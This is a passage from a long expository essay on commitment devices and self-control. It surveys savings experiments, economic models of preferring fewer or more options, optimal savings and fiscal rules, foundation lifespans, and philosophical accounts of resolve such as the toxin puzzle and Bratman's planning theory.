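| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restricted withdrawals (Ashraf and colleagues) | 28% | 50% made another deposit | No access to the money until the goal |
| Deposit against smoking (Giné and colleagues) | 11% | 34% passed the six-month test | The deposit, 277 pesos on average |
| Fixed instalments (John) | 27% | 45% completed the plan | 150–300 pesos |
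| Restricted withdrawals (John) | 42% | 21% made another deposit | No access to the money until the goal |
| Work targets (Kaur and colleagues) | 36% | 97% of targets met | Half a day's pay |

A low follow-through rate doesn't prove that a device is harmful, since a smoker who fails the test may still have smoked less for months. The savers who defaulted immediately are a clearer case of harm, and John's model explains how they could have chosen the device by mistake.

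Suppose a saver earns 1,000 pesos in each of two months and wants something that costs 1,600 and is worth 2,000 to her. To buy it, she has to save 600 in the first month, which raises the value she gets in the second from 1,000 to 2,000. Beforehand, she weighs both months equally and wants to save. But if her β is 0.5, the extra 1,000 counts for only 500 once the first month arrives. That is less than the 600 she would have to save, so she spends it. A penalty of 100 for not saving would be just enough to change her mind.

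Now suppose she knows she is biased but thinks her β is 0.58. She expects the extra 1,000 to count for 580, so she thinks a penalty of 20 will be enough. When the month comes, the extra 1,000 counts for only 500. Avoiding the penalty brings that to 520, which is still less than 600, so she spends the money and pays the 20.

| Penalty | Does she save? | Gain or loss compared with no device |
| --- | --- | --- |
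| 0 | No | 0 |
| 20 | No | −20 |
| 90 | No | −90 |
| 100 | Yes | +400 |
| 300 | Yes | +400 |

The gain and loss are measured by her earlier self's standards, but her later self would also have preferred no contract to paying a penalty for what she would have done anyway. Strengthening a device that is too weak makes things worse until it is strong enough to work. A bank that set a minimum penalty of 50 to help savers would raise this saver's loss from 20 to 50.

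Even slight overconfidence can cause the failure. In John's model, people might lose their income and have to pay the penalty because they cannot save. They therefore choose the lowest penalty they think will work, and anyone who underestimates her bias at all chooses one that is too low. The workers in India could not make this mistake in the same way, because the firm set the penalty and they chose only the target.

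The timing of the defaults is evidence against bad luck as an alternative explanation. John's clients mostly either stopped after the opening deposit or completed the whole plan, whereas random setbacks should have interrupted many of them partway through. She also measured how aware people were of their bias by combining their choices between payments at different times with their own reports of temptation. At a given level of bias, more aware people were less likely to take the contract, but when they did, they chose higher penalties and defaulted less. This fits her explanation, although the measure is only a proxy for awareness.

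### Why few people want a device

Take-up depends a lot on whose money is at stake. In the studies Dean lists, an average of 22% of participants accepted a contract with a penalty when they risked their own money, compared with 47% when the experimenters supplied the money. Devices that removed an option had an average take-up of 45%. Few formal commitment devices exist outside experiments, and behavioural economists created most of them.

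One explanation is that people don't know they need a device, like the naive viewer who expects to stop after one episode. But more self-knowledge doesn't always increase demand for devices. Suppose the saver in the last example has an even chance of losing her income in each month. She then has a one-in-four chance of being able to buy what she wants, so her expected gain from a working plan is 100. If her β is 0.4, she needs a penalty of 280, and has an even chance of paying it through no fault of her own. The expected cost is 140, which is more than the gain, so she should decline. If she wrongly thinks her β is 0.6, she believes a penalty of 120 is enough, expects it to cost her 60 on average, and signs. That penalty is too small for her actual β, so she defaults.

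People may also turn down a commitment device because they want to keep their options open. Dean describes a laboratory experiment, run with McNeill, in which 124 people chose between contracts for solving addition problems. One contract paid 20 cents for 20 problems, another paid 40 cents for 50, and a flexible contract offered both options. Someone who feared she would settle for 20 should have preferred the contract that paid only for 50. Only 6% preferred commitment, while 35% preferred flexibility. People who valued the flexible contract above the one for 50 were also more likely to do the smaller number of problems (37%, compared with 9% of everyone else). But the task was only adding numbers for an hour or less, and demand for commitment may be higher where temptation is stronger, as it is with cigarettes.

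Some people want a commitment device even though they expect to resist temptation without it. Dean also describes an experiment by Toussaert in which 120 people did a dull attention task and could give up part of their pay to read a story about another participant's life. 43 of them preferred not to have the story available, but only one of the 43 predicted that a person with the same preferences would read it. They seem to have wanted to avoid the effort of resisting. A device can spare people that effort even if it doesn't change what they do.

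These rates may still overstate how many people really want to bind themselves. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022) offered people some contracts that rewarded them only if they went to the gym often enough, and others that rewarded them only if they stayed below a set number of visits. About half of the people who took a contract for more visits also took one for fewer, which is hard to explain as a response to a single self-control problem. People who are unsure what an offer is worth will sometimes accept one they shouldn't, and if most people would do best to decline, such errors raise take-up. Carrera and colleagues also found that making people more aware of their inconsistency reduced demand. The contracts for more visits did increase exercise, so a device can change behaviour even when it attracts people who would do better to decline it.

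A person can badly want a commitment device and never get one. Andreou argues in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* that suitable devices may be hard to identify or obtain, and that a procrastinator can put off looking for one just as she puts off the task. Her failure to bind herself therefore doesn't prove that she is insincere about her goal.

### Does the earlier self have the right to decide?

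A commitment device gives the earlier self power over the later one, but the two selves don't always disagree about using it. A device that stops the sophisticated television viewer after one episode serves both of her selves, since she would otherwise watch nothing. For the naive viewer, who would otherwise watch two, the same device overrides the later self and needs a different justification.

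Cowen objects to what he calls the command view of self-management, in which a person does well if her planning self wins. He argues that the planning self can be too strong. Kant, for example, scheduled his meals, walks and bedtime to the minute, and a biographer wrote that he followed rules with painful anxiety. Neither self fully considers the harm it does to the other, so a planning self with effective commitment devices may overuse them. Impulses also bring fun and creativity, and an occasional lapse can keep a diet from collapsing.

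The impulsive self can also use commitment devices, so the self that binds the other is not always the wiser one. Cowen cites Robert Merton's study of a wartime radio campaign for war bonds, in which some listeners phoned in a pledge immediately to commit themselves before they had second thoughts. Cowen acknowledges that he relies mostly on argument and anecdote, and he accepts that the planning self may need to win when it comes to alcohol and hard drugs.

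Cowen was arguing partly against Elster, who had written in 1985 that the two selves are not usually equals. In Elster's view, the self that wants to stop drinking can anticipate what the other will do, while the self that wants to drink rarely plans ahead this way. This explains why the planner tends to win, but it doesn't show that the planner should win. A better argument for the planner is that, from a distance, it can weigh all the affected days equally. John measures welfare from this point of view, so that no period gets extra weight just because it is the present. This argument gives an earlier self authority only if that self is at a distance from the days it plans. An agent that plans on the first day of a chore is already biased, and a planner who sees no value in spontaneity will leave it out of the plan however far ahead it plans.

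A legal version of the dispute concerns people who change their minds after thinking again. Bagchi (2018), in *Contract and the Problem of Fickle People*, argues that long commitments let older plans and values prevail over updated ones. People have limited knowledge and keep reconsidering what matters to them, which she regards as part of being a moral agent. If someone signs a long contract in her twenties and no longer believes in the work in her forties, she may have reconsidered its value rather than given in to temptation.

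The legal philosopher Dori Kimel had defended promises against this kind of worry. He argued that the autonomy worth protecting concerns lasting and important matters, and he associated changes of mind with passing whims. He also argued that people can limit what they promise, for instance by promising only to try, and that recipients should often release them if a promise becomes too burdensome. Bagchi replies that only the earlier self can write such limits into a promise, and that someone with no doubts will see no reason to. Release is also more likely when circumstances have changed than when the person who promised has changed, since the other side has little reason to release someone who no longer values the relationship.

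Bagchi thinks that contract law already strikes a reasonable balance, and she doesn't conclude that people should be free to break agreements at others' expense. Courts usually order someone who breaks a contract to pay damages rather than perform it, and they won't enforce overly broad bans on working for a competitor or contracts that sell a person into slavery. A device that charges a penalty leaves a similar way out, unlike one that removes an option. The case for leaving a way out seems stronger for private devices than for contracts, because often nobody else is relying on the plan.

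The question of authority is hardest for Ulysses contracts in psychiatry. A person with a recurring illness such as bipolar disorder states, while she is well, that doctors should treat her during a future episode even if she refuses at the time. If she does refuse, the doctors follow her earlier instructions despite her current objections. Unlike a saver who can get out of a commitment by paying a penalty, she may have no way out. She may also have changed her mind for good reasons, perhaps because of the treatment's side effects, and the doctors may mistake her refusal for a symptom.

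The main reply is that an episode can damage the judgement she would need to revise her instructions, so refusing treatment during one is not the kind of rethinking that Bagchi wants to protect. After she recovers, she may again want what she wanted before. If she had no contract, others might still treat her against her will, but later and on terms she had no part in choosing. This reply depends on being able to tell an episode from a change of mind. She can make that easier by describing her warning signs in the contract and naming someone she trusts to help judge them. She should also be able to cancel the contract whenever she is well, since a refusal then has at least as much authority as the original instructions.

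Andreou thinks Ulysses contracts can also suit people who are not ill. Suppose each of a person's monthly selves wants a comfortable retirement but would rather leave the saving to the others, because one month's contribution makes almost no difference. If each self acts on this preference, none of them saves. A contract that makes every self save its share overrides what each wants to do that month, but they all prefer the result to having no savings.

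## How much freedom a plan should leave

A commitment device shortens the list of things a person can do later. Economists call such a list a menu and study how people rank menus before choosing from them. Suppose a woman chooses a restaurant in the morning and orders at lunchtime. In the morning, she would rather have a vegetarian dish for lunch than a hamburger. One restaurant serves only the vegetarian dish, another serves only hamburgers, and a third serves both.

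If she is sure to want the vegetarian dish at noon, the third restaurant is exactly as good as the first. Economists have given two opposite explanations for why she might still care which one she chooses.

### Longer and shorter menus

In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979), a menu is always at least as good as any part of it, and two menus combined can be better than either one alone. Kreps added a further axiom: if new options add nothing to a menu, they also add nothing to a larger menu that contains it. A person whose ranking of menus is complete, consistent and satisfies both axioms behaves as if she were unsure of her future tastes. She values a menu A at

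V(A) = Σ_s max_{x in A} U(x, s)

where s runs over the tastes she might have, and U(x, s) includes the weight she gives to each. For every possible taste she takes the best option on the menu, and then she adds up the results. An extra option can raise some of these maximums and can never lower one. Kreps later reinterpreted the model as one of unforeseen contingencies, since a person can want to keep her options open without being able to list what might happen.

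Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, explained why she might prefer the shorter menu. They kept the usual axioms of expected utility theory, applied to menus, and added one called Set Betweenness. If menu A is at least as good as menu B, then the two combined are no better than A and no worse than B. The value of a menu is then

U(A) = max_{x in A} [u(x) + v(x)] − max_{y in A} v(y)

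Here u is how she ranks the dishes when she can commit to one, and v is how tempting each dish is. At lunchtime she orders the dish with the highest u + v. The cost of self-control is the v of the most tempting dish on the menu minus the v of the dish she orders.

Let u be 10 for the vegetarian dish and 4 for the hamburger, and let v be 0 for the vegetarian dish. If v is 3 for the hamburger, u + v is 10 for the vegetarian dish and 7 for the hamburger, so she orders the vegetarian dish, but resisting the hamburger lowers her utility by 3. If v is 8 for the hamburger, its total rises to 12 and she orders it. The table also includes a woman who is unsure of her taste and is equally likely to value the vegetarian dish and the hamburger at 10 and 4 or at 6 and 9.

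| The woman is | Vegetarian only | Both dishes | Hamburger only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sure of her taste | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Unsure of her taste | 8 | 9.5 | 6.5 |
| Tempted, but resists | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Tempted, and gives in | 10 | 4 | 4 |

The woman who resists would pay up to 3 to keep a hamburger off the menu, even though she would never order it. Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, ran the experiment with the tempting story to look for people like this woman, and found that they made up between a quarter and a third of the participants.

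The woman in Gul and Pesendorfer's example has the same preferences throughout, and they cover what she could have ordered as well as what she eats. Removing the hamburger therefore makes her unambiguously better off, whereas in Strotz's framework it pleases one self at the expense of another. Gul and Pesendorfer's approach is convenient for economists, but it assumes an answer to the dispute over whether the earlier self should have authority. The function u is her morning ranking, and someone who shares Cowen's doubts about planners can still ask why that ranking should count for more than her ranking at lunchtime.

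Set Betweenness is also a strong assumption, because it makes only the most tempting option matter. Suppose a dieter craves ice cream on a quarter of evenings and crisps on another quarter. With only one of the two in the house, he slips on a quarter of evenings. With both, he slips on half, so the combined menu is worse than either, which the axiom forbids. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledged that random temptation could have this effect. In *Temptation driven preferences*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini argued that the axiom excludes forms of temptation that may be important in applications, and proposed weaker axioms.

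*Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) had already fit both explanations into one formula by extending Kreps's model to people who want commitment in some contingencies. The person takes the best option for each possible taste and adds up the results, but some tastes can have a negative weight. With only positive weights, this is Kreps's model. Gul and Pesendorfer's model has one taste with a positive weight, u + v, and one with a negative weight, v. Most people probably have tastes of both kinds, so whether they should lengthen or shorten a menu depends on the relative sizes of the positive and negative terms.

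### A second episode that is sometimes worth watching

The television viewer can have both problems at once. Suppose that, with probability q, a friend drops by during the first episode and wants to watch the next one with her. She can't tell in advance whether he will come. If he does, her earlier self values one episode at 4, because she would have to send him away, and two at 12. If he doesn't, one episode is still worth 10 and two are worth 2.

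Without a device, she watches two episodes every day, and her earlier self expects a value of 2(1 − q) + 12q, or 2 + 10q. If an app turns the television off after one episode, the expected value is 10(1 − q) + 4q, or 10 − 6q. Both equal 7 when q = ½. She should therefore use the app if the friend comes less than half the time and leave herself free if he comes more often. Leaving the television off is worth 6, which is always less than the better of the other two options.

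A penalty can do better than either. On ordinary days the later self gains 3 from watching the second episode. Suppose she gains 8 when the friend is there. Any penalty between 3 and 8 then stops her from watching on ordinary days but not when the friend is there. The best penalty is just above 3, because she will sometimes incur it. If it takes the same number of units from both selves, the earlier self expects 10(1 − q) + (12 − 3)q, or about 10 − q.

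| Chance that the friend comes | No device | App | Penalty just above 3 | The right choice every day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 3 | 9.4 | 9.9 | 10.2 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 7 | 9.5 | 11 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 5.2 | 9.2 | 11.6 |

The penalty is better than the app if there is any chance of a visit, and better than no device until q reaches 8/11, or about 0.73. Above that, she would pay the penalty so often that she would do better to accept the wasted afternoons.

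A person who pays a penalty hasn't necessarily failed. The viewer who pays when her friend is there is using the device as intended. The default rate in John's trial is therefore weak evidence of harm on its own, but it is stronger evidence because most defaulters stopped so early.

The penalty works because the later self wants the second episode more on the days when it is worth having. Suppose instead that she is tired on ordinary days and gains 9 from continuing, while she still gains 8 when her friend is there. A penalty above 9 stops her on both kinds of day, and one below 8 stops her on neither and costs her money. If the penalty is between 8 and 9, she sends her friend away and pays to watch alone on ordinary days. No penalty separates the days correctly, so she must again choose between the app and complete freedom. A penalty allows the later self to deviate only when she wants to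 strongly enough, and for a smoker or a gambler, the strength of that desire may have little to do with how good the reason is.

She could also let someone check the reason. If a check reduces her payoff by a, and she asks for one only when her friend is there, her expected payoff is 10(1 − q) + (12 − a)q, which is better than with the penalty if a is below 3. The bank in the Philippines similarly released savings for documented emergencies. Halac and Yared, in *Commitment vs Flexibility with Costly Verification*, studied checks in a case where the agent knows more than the rule-setter but is biased towards doing too much. If checks reduce the payoff little enough, the best arrangement is a limit with an escape clause. The agent can do anything up to the limit, and if the limit constrains the agent enough, the agent can ask for a check and get the appropriate action. If checks reduce the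 payoff more, it may be better to check only requests of intermediate size.

Timing can also solve the problem. If her friend always texted before the break, she could install the app on ordinary days only and make the right choice every day. She needs a moment when she has the news but doesn't yet feel the temptation. Stovall (2013) built a model around such a moment in *Temptation with Uncertain Normative Preferences*. The agent is tempted and unsure what is best, and chooses in three stages. It prefers to keep its options open at the first stage and wants to be able to commit at the second. A person who expects to learn something useful should therefore wait to commit until she has learned it, as long as she won't yet be tempted.

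### The best rule for saving

The viewer had only a few options, but a saver can choose to save any amount. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) examines which amounts a saver should leave open to her later self.

A saver has an income of y to divide between spending c now and saving k for later. Her earlier self values a division at θU(c) + W(k), where θ measures her need for current spending. Her later self values it at θU(c) + βW(k), so the two selves disagree only about how much weight to put on savings. The earlier self chooses a set of permitted divisions before she knows θ, and the later self picks one of them after learning it. Nobody else can observe θ, so the permitted set can't depend on it. The saver also can't buy insurance that would give her more money in times of need.

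The earlier self should permit every division if β is 1, but only one if she knows θ in advance. The choice is less obvious when β is not 1 and she doesn't know θ.

In this example, income is 100, U and W are both logarithms, and θ is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.2. The earlier self would like to spend 44.4 when the need is low and 54.5 when it is high. The conditions that Amador and colleagues give lead to the following best rules.

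| β | Free later self spends (low need, high need) | Best permitted amounts (low need, high need) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 47.1 and 57.1 | 44.4 and 54.5 |
| 0.75 | 51.6 and 61.5 | 46.8 and 56.4 |
| 0.5 | 61.5 and 70.6 | 50 and 50 |

At β = 0.9, the earlier self gets exactly what she wants by permitting only her two preferred amounts, 44.4 for a low need and 54.5 for a high one. When the need is low, the later self would most like to spend 47.1, but prefers 44.4 to 54.5. At β = 0.75, the later self would choose 54.5 even when the need was low. The earlier self prevents this by raising both amounts. The smaller one becomes more attractive, and the larger one leaves so little for later that it is worthwhile only when the need is high. At β = 0.5, getting the later self to choose different amounts for low and high needs would require too much spending, so the earlier self does better by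 permitting a single amount.

The switch comes at β = 0.8/1.2, or two-thirds, the ratio of the low need to the high need. A biased self with need θ makes the same choices as an unbiased one with need θ/β. At β = 0.5, a saver with the low need of 0.8 therefore chooses as if the need were 1.6, which is above even the high need of 1.2. More generally, the best amount of flexibility falls as temptation grows relative to the spread of needs, according to the 2003 working paper.

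### Why there is always a minimum

Suppose the need can be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, with every value equally likely, and β is 0.8. A later self with a need of 1.2 behaves like an unbiased one with a need of 1.5, the largest possible. Above 1.2, the later self wants to spend more than any possible need would justify. If the rule let it spend more as its need rose from 1.2 to 1.5, all of the extra spending would exceed what the earlier self would choose even for a need of 1.5. So the rule should give the later self the same division for every need in that range.

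Amador and colleagues proved that this argument holds for any range of needs with an upper limit, and that the common treatment should start somewhat below the point where requests become unjustifiable. In this example it starts at a need of 1.0. The saver can implement it with a minimum-savings rule that binds only when her need is above that level. The minimum is the amount the earlier self would save if she knew only that the need was above 1.0. These needs average 1.25, so the minimum is 100/2.25, or 44.4.

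| β | Minimum savings out of 100 | How often the rule binds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 42.3 | 27% |
| 0.8 | 44.4 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 48.3 | 86% |
| 0.5 | 50.0 | always |

The rule can require too much saving or allow too little. At β = 0.8, a saver with the greatest need must save 44.4, though even her earlier self would have wanted her to save only 40. With the smallest need, she saves 61.5 instead of the ideal 66.7. Making her save more would mean raising the minimum for savers with greater need or prohibiting some amounts above it.

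Forbidding some amounts above the minimum is sometimes worthwhile. Suppose the rule forbids saving between 50 and 55. A later self who would have saved 54 may save 55 instead, which the earlier self prefers, but one who would have saved 51 may drop to 50, which the earlier self likes less. Savers with lower needs move up, so the gap helps if low needs are much more common than slightly higher ones. Amador and colleagues found the exact condition under which no such gap helps and the best rule is just a minimum. In the range where the rule leaves the saver free, a 1% increase in need must not reduce the density of needs by more than (2 − β)/(1 − β) per cent. That limit is 6% at β = 0.8 and 3% at β = 0.5. The condition always holds when all needs are equally likely, and almost any distribution meets it when temptation is weak.

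The saver can carry out such a rule by putting the minimum into an illiquid account, which she can't open until the second period, and keeping the rest where she can reach it. The result also holds over many periods if needs in different periods are independent. It holds too for people who can resist temptation with effort, or who don't know how strong it will be.

The best rule also depends on whether needs have an upper limit. Amador and colleagues also considered needs that follow a Pareto distribution, which has no maximum. The chance of a need greater than x is then proportional to x^−α. If α is below 1/(1 − β), which is 5 at β = 0.8, the best rule is complete freedom, because very large needs are common enough that any limit would do too much harm. If α is higher, the best rule permits only one division. A saver who isn't sure how bad an emergency could be therefore has a reason to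 be careful about a minimum with no exceptions.

### When the best rule wastes money

The viewer's best device made her pay a penalty that benefited nobody in the example. Amador and colleagues call this money burning. They concluded that a saver with two possible needs never has to burn money, since she can discourage overspending by making it reduce her savings more, as in the case where β was 0.75. With three possible needs, they found that burning money could be worthwhile, for instance if the middle need is rare enough that the saver seldom pays the penalty.

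Attila Ambrus and Georgy Egorov corrected this in a comment published in 2013. They showed that the best rule can include waste even with two possible needs, and that with a continuous range of needs, the waste can affect the savers with the greatest need.

A loss of savings can discourage overspending only if the overspending leaves some savings to lose. Suppose income is 4, U(c) is 2√c, W(k) is k and β is 0.6. The need is usually 1, but there is a 10% chance that it is 2. The earlier self would like to spend 1 when the need is low and everything when it is high. But a later self with a low need values spending everything at 4 and spending 1 at 2 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.8, so it would spend everything too. The saver can't deter this by taking savings away, because spending everything leaves none to take.

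The best rule without waste is to spend 1.21 whatever happens, which is worth 5.21 to the earlier self. A better rule, worth 5.27, lets the later self either spend 1.16 and save the rest, or spend 3.72, save nothing and throw away 0.28. The later self is just willing to save when the need is low, so the earlier self loses the 0.28 only one time in ten.

The case for a simple minimum still holds after the correction, because the proof that the best rule consists only of a minimum, given the condition on how needs are distributed, doesn't rely on the mistaken step. But the correction does mean that a well-designed plan can include a penalty that destroys something, particularly for someone who has little left to lose by overspending.

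### Needs that last

A high need today often helps predict the need tomorrow, but the result for many periods assumes that it doesn't. Halac and Yared (2014), in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Persistent Shocks*, studied a government that is biased towards spending now and privately learns in each period whether the need for spending is high or low. The practical question is how to write fiscal rules, such as limits on debt or deficits. The number of countries with such rules rose from 7 in 1990 to 80 in 2009.

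If needs are independent over time, the best long-run plan consists of the best rule for each period, and no government would want to change it before learning its current need. If needs persist, the plan can do better by making tomorrow's rules depend on today's spending. A government that spends a lot today gets rules that are too lax tomorrow.

The threat of lax rules can discourage spending because the government knows, before it sees tomorrow's need, that it will be tempted to overspend. Suppose its loss from lax rules is 10 if tomorrow's need is low and zero if it is high, and that needs stay the same with probability 0.8. A government with a low need today expects a loss of 8, while one with a high need expects a loss of 2. The threat therefore mainly deters governments that have no good reason to spend. If needs were independent over time, both would expect a loss of 5, and the threat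 would deter them equally.

The plan has serious drawbacks. Every high need weakens later discipline until a low need restores it. After a series of high needs, the distortions alternate between larger and smaller, and in the long run the government can end up with the maximum possible debt. The plan also requires more commitment than an ordinary limit. Once the lax rules are due to take effect, everyone would prefer sensible ones, so a government that can rewrite its rules each year will do so, and its predecessor will know that the threat of lax rules is empty. If nothing prevents this, the best available rule is a debt limit that depends only on current debt and the most recent need.

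### What people pay for

If people differ in how much temptation and how much new information they expect, some should pay to have fewer future choices and others to have more. Marco Casari tested this with money paid after real delays. He defined a preference for commitment as willingness to pay for a smaller set of future choices, and a preference for flexibility as willingness to pay for a larger one. In the 2006 version of his study, he found demand for both, and exponential discounting couldn't account for the choices of two-thirds of the participants.

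Casari's experiment tested whether people reverse their choices because their preferences shift or because the future is uncertain. Someone who expects her preferences to shift should want commitment, while someone who expects new information should want flexibility. The published version, *Pre-commitment and flexibility in a time decision experiment* (Casari, 2009), concludes that commitment was widespread enough to favour shifting preferences as the explanation.

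His later work gave more weight to uncertainty. In *Choice Reversal without Temptation*, Casari and Dragone (2015) asked people to rank three dates for listening to 20 minutes of annoying noise, which were immediately, in two weeks and in four weeks. Everyone was to receive €30 after attending three sessions. An impatient person, with or without present bias, should put the noise off for as long as possible and have no reason to change her mind later. Only 11 of 161 participants ranked the dates from latest to earliest. About two-thirds wanted the noise immediately, and many of those who could revise their ranking did. Temptation alone could not have caused these revisions. Of the 114 people asked to bid for the right to revise their ranking two weeks later, 44 showed a demand for this flexibility.

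In *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, Cofone (2026) adapted Casari's design to decisions about personal data. He offered 357 people a $5 coffee voucher, or a $7 one if they let a website publish their name and favourite drink. They could choose immediately or wait a week for more details about the website, and all vouchers arrived on the same date. When waiting cost a dollar, 14.4% still waited. When choosing immediately cost a dollar, 10% still took the private voucher at once, which Cofone counts as paying for commitment. He concludes that uncertainty matters more than temptation in these decisions.

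The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The two percentages represent 17 and 12 people. Another 29% gave up a dollar to take the larger voucher immediately, so 39% paid to decide early. Most of them may just have wanted to be finished, but the same could be true of those who took the private voucher. Cofone puts more weight on how people responded to the prices. When both choices were free, 22% of people waited. In other groups, charging for an early decision raised that share to 61%, while charging for waiting lowered it only to 14%. But since only 22% waited when both were free, far fewer people could switch to deciding early than to waiting.

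In these experiments, people wanted flexibility when they had reason to expect new information. This may be why demand for commitment varies so much between studies. Participants choosing between two dates for receiving money have little to learn, while someone planning next year's savings has a lot to learn. The experiments also can't easily identify people who want both commitment and flexibility, because someone who would pay for a required minimum with freedom above it has to choose between more and less freedom overall.

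### How long a foundation should last

The same problem arises for organisations. A person who sets up a charitable foundation can require it to continue forever, require it to close on a certain date or let later boards decide. Jaag (2026), in *Organizational Lifespan as Commitment*, worked out when each option is best.

He starts with a case where freedom is never worse. If one decision-maker, or several with the same goals, chooses both how much to invest in the foundation and whether to keep it open, a fixed lifespan can't help, because a free board can follow any plan that works under a perpetual charter. Perpetuity can be better only if it changes what someone else does.

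In Jaag's model that person is an early manager, whose effort builds up the foundation's skills and relationships. No contract can specify this effort, and the later board can't observe it. The manager gets only part of the benefit, and only if the foundation survives. Suppose the foundation's work has an 80% chance of being worth 100 and a 20% chance of being worth −60 because conditions change. Each unit of the manager's effort e adds 10 if the foundation stays open, and the manager receives half of that. The effort lowers the manager's own payoff by e²/2.

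| | Board free to close | Perpetual charter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manager's effort | 4 | 5 |
| Value in good conditions | 140 | 150 |
| Value in bad conditions | 0 (closed) | −10 |
| Expected value after the cost of effort | 104 | 105.5 |

The free board closes the foundation in bad conditions, so the manager works less. The perpetual charter keeps a harmful foundation open one time in five, but the manager's extra effort more than makes up for the harm. The charter would lose this advantage if bad conditions made the work worth −70 instead of −60, because its value would fall to 103.5, below the free board's. It would also lose the advantage if the founder chose the effort herself and counted the full benefit. She would choose an effort of 10, which would make the foundation worth 40 even in bad conditions, so a free board would keep it open too.

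A closing date solves the opposite problem. Later board members who enjoy the status or control of their positions may keep the foundation going after it has stopped being useful. If the founder expects this, and expects the work eventually to do more harm than good, she should set a closing date somewhat later than the point at which another year stops being worthwhile in itself, because a longer life for the foundation also gives its early manager a reason to work harder.

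Jaag proves that each case is possible, but he doesn't estimate how often real foundations fall into each one. He also separates an organisation's lifespan from its other promises. A foundation that wants its grant recipients to make long-term investments can sign long grants, and it then doesn't need to exist forever to be reliable.

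## Keeping to a plan by resolve alone

Commitment devices, savings rules and charters change what the later self can do or the penalties it faces. The resolute television viewer changes neither, but turns the show off after one episode even though by then she values stopping at 6 and continuing at 9. She is still free to keep watching if a friend drops by. Anyone who could count on her resolve in this way would rarely need to bind herself.

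In the experiments with gambles, a fair number of people seemed to keep to their plans in this way. Philosophers ask whether doing so is rational. On what Michael Bratman called the standard view, an act's rationality depends on how well it serves the agent's preferences at the time. On this view, a viewer who turns the show off while wanting to watch more is making a mistake, however well the rest of her afternoon goes.

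### The toxin and the self-torturer

Philosophers often test theories of resolve on two thought experiments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes both in its entry on dynamic choice, which Andreou revised in 2025.

In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983), a billionaire offers you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. You don't have to drink it to get the money. By the afternoon the money will either be in your account or not, and drinking can't change that. You may not hire a hypnotist or arrange a penalty for backing out.

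Most people would gladly accept a day of illness for a million dollars. But someone who follows her preferences will have no reason to drink the toxin in the afternoon, and she can see this at midnight. She can't intend to do something she is confident she won't do, so she doesn't get the money.

Warren Quinn's self-torturer (1993) wears a device with settings from 0 to 1000 that passes an electric current through his body. Once a week he can move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never go back permanently. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so every week he prefers to move up. But the high settings are excruciating, and he would rather be at 0 with no money than at 1000 with $10 million. His preferences form a loop, and if he acts on them every week, he ends up in agony. Quinn thought most people resemble him, since one more bite of food makes no visible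 difference to their weight but very many bites do.

Preferences don't change in either case. The person with the toxin always ranks the money without the illness first, the money with the illness second, and neither third. The self-torturer's preferences form the same loop every week.

Foresight helps the self-torturer only by luck, because where he stops depends on where the dial ends. Suppose he thinks the money is worth a rise of at most 300 settings. Reasoning back from the top, he predicts that he would go on to 1000 from any setting between 700 and 999. He would stop at 699, because going on would mean a rise of 301. By the same reasoning he would also stop at 398 and at 97, so starting from 0, he would end up at 97 with $970,000. If the dial had ended at 903, he would have refused the first step and earned nothing. It seems more sensible to plan to stop at some tolerable setting,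 such as 200, if he can keep to the plan.

### Plans and later regret

On Bratman's account, plans help people with limited time and attention by letting them settle some questions early and fill in the details later. Verbeek (2007), in *Rational Self-Commitment*, gives the example of someone who plans to attend a conference, then has to work out how to get there and stops considering whether to go to a faculty meeting on the same day. Plans are useful in this way only if people don't keep reconsidering them.

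Much of this stability comes from habit. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman argues that a person who keeps to a plan without thinking about it can be rational because her habits about when to reconsider serve her well overall. He limits the argument to avoid what J. J. C. Smart called rule-worship, which means following a generally useful rule even when breaking it would clearly be better.

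A tempted person often does think about whether to keep to the plan. Bruxvoort (2023), in *Resolution and Resolve*, quotes Bratman's example of Ann, who loves fine beer with dinner and a good book afterwards. Before dinner she prefers one beer and the book. After the first beer she briefly prefers a second, even though she can't concentrate on a book after two.

For such cases, Bratman proposed a no-regret condition, which lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) divide into two parts. Ann meets both, because at the end of her plan she will be glad if she kept to it and will regret it if she didn't. She can therefore rationally stop at one beer. Bratman allows that regret is sometimes misguided, so he doesn't treat avoiding it as an absolute rule.

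Drinking the toxin fails this condition because the person would later regret having made himself ill for nothing. Bratman's planner would therefore refuse to drink. He knows this at midnight, so he can't form the intention to drink and doesn't get the million.

The prospect of regret gives the self-torturer a reason to stop at exactly 200, as he planned, only if he can't trust himself to stop after one exception. In that case, wanting one more step would be enough to change his plan next week as well as this week, and he would reach a setting he regrets. But if he could move to 201 and then stop, he would have another $10,000, feel no different and have little to regret.

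Hinchman's *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (2010) offers a counterexample to Bratman's condition and ties regret to self-trust instead. His account depends on how the agent will later view the relation between the self that formed the intention and the self that acted.

Under the no-regret condition, Ann still acts against her preference at dinner. Bratman (2017) tries to remove this conflict in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*. People normally think that someone who acts against her own present evaluation has failed to govern herself, yet they also regard willpower as a central example of self-government. Bratman proposes that Ann can care about governing her life over time as well as at each moment. At dinner, this concern counts in favour of one beer, because that is what she planned and what she will endorse later. If it matters enough to her, she comes to judge that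 one beer is best, and she can keep to her plan without acting against her evaluation.

In the television example, this concern would have to add more than 3 to the value of stopping for the viewer to skip the second episode. Bratman accepts that other concerns will sometimes outweigh it. He also doesn't count Ulysses at the mast as governing himself over time, because the ropes prevent him from governing himself while the Sirens sing.

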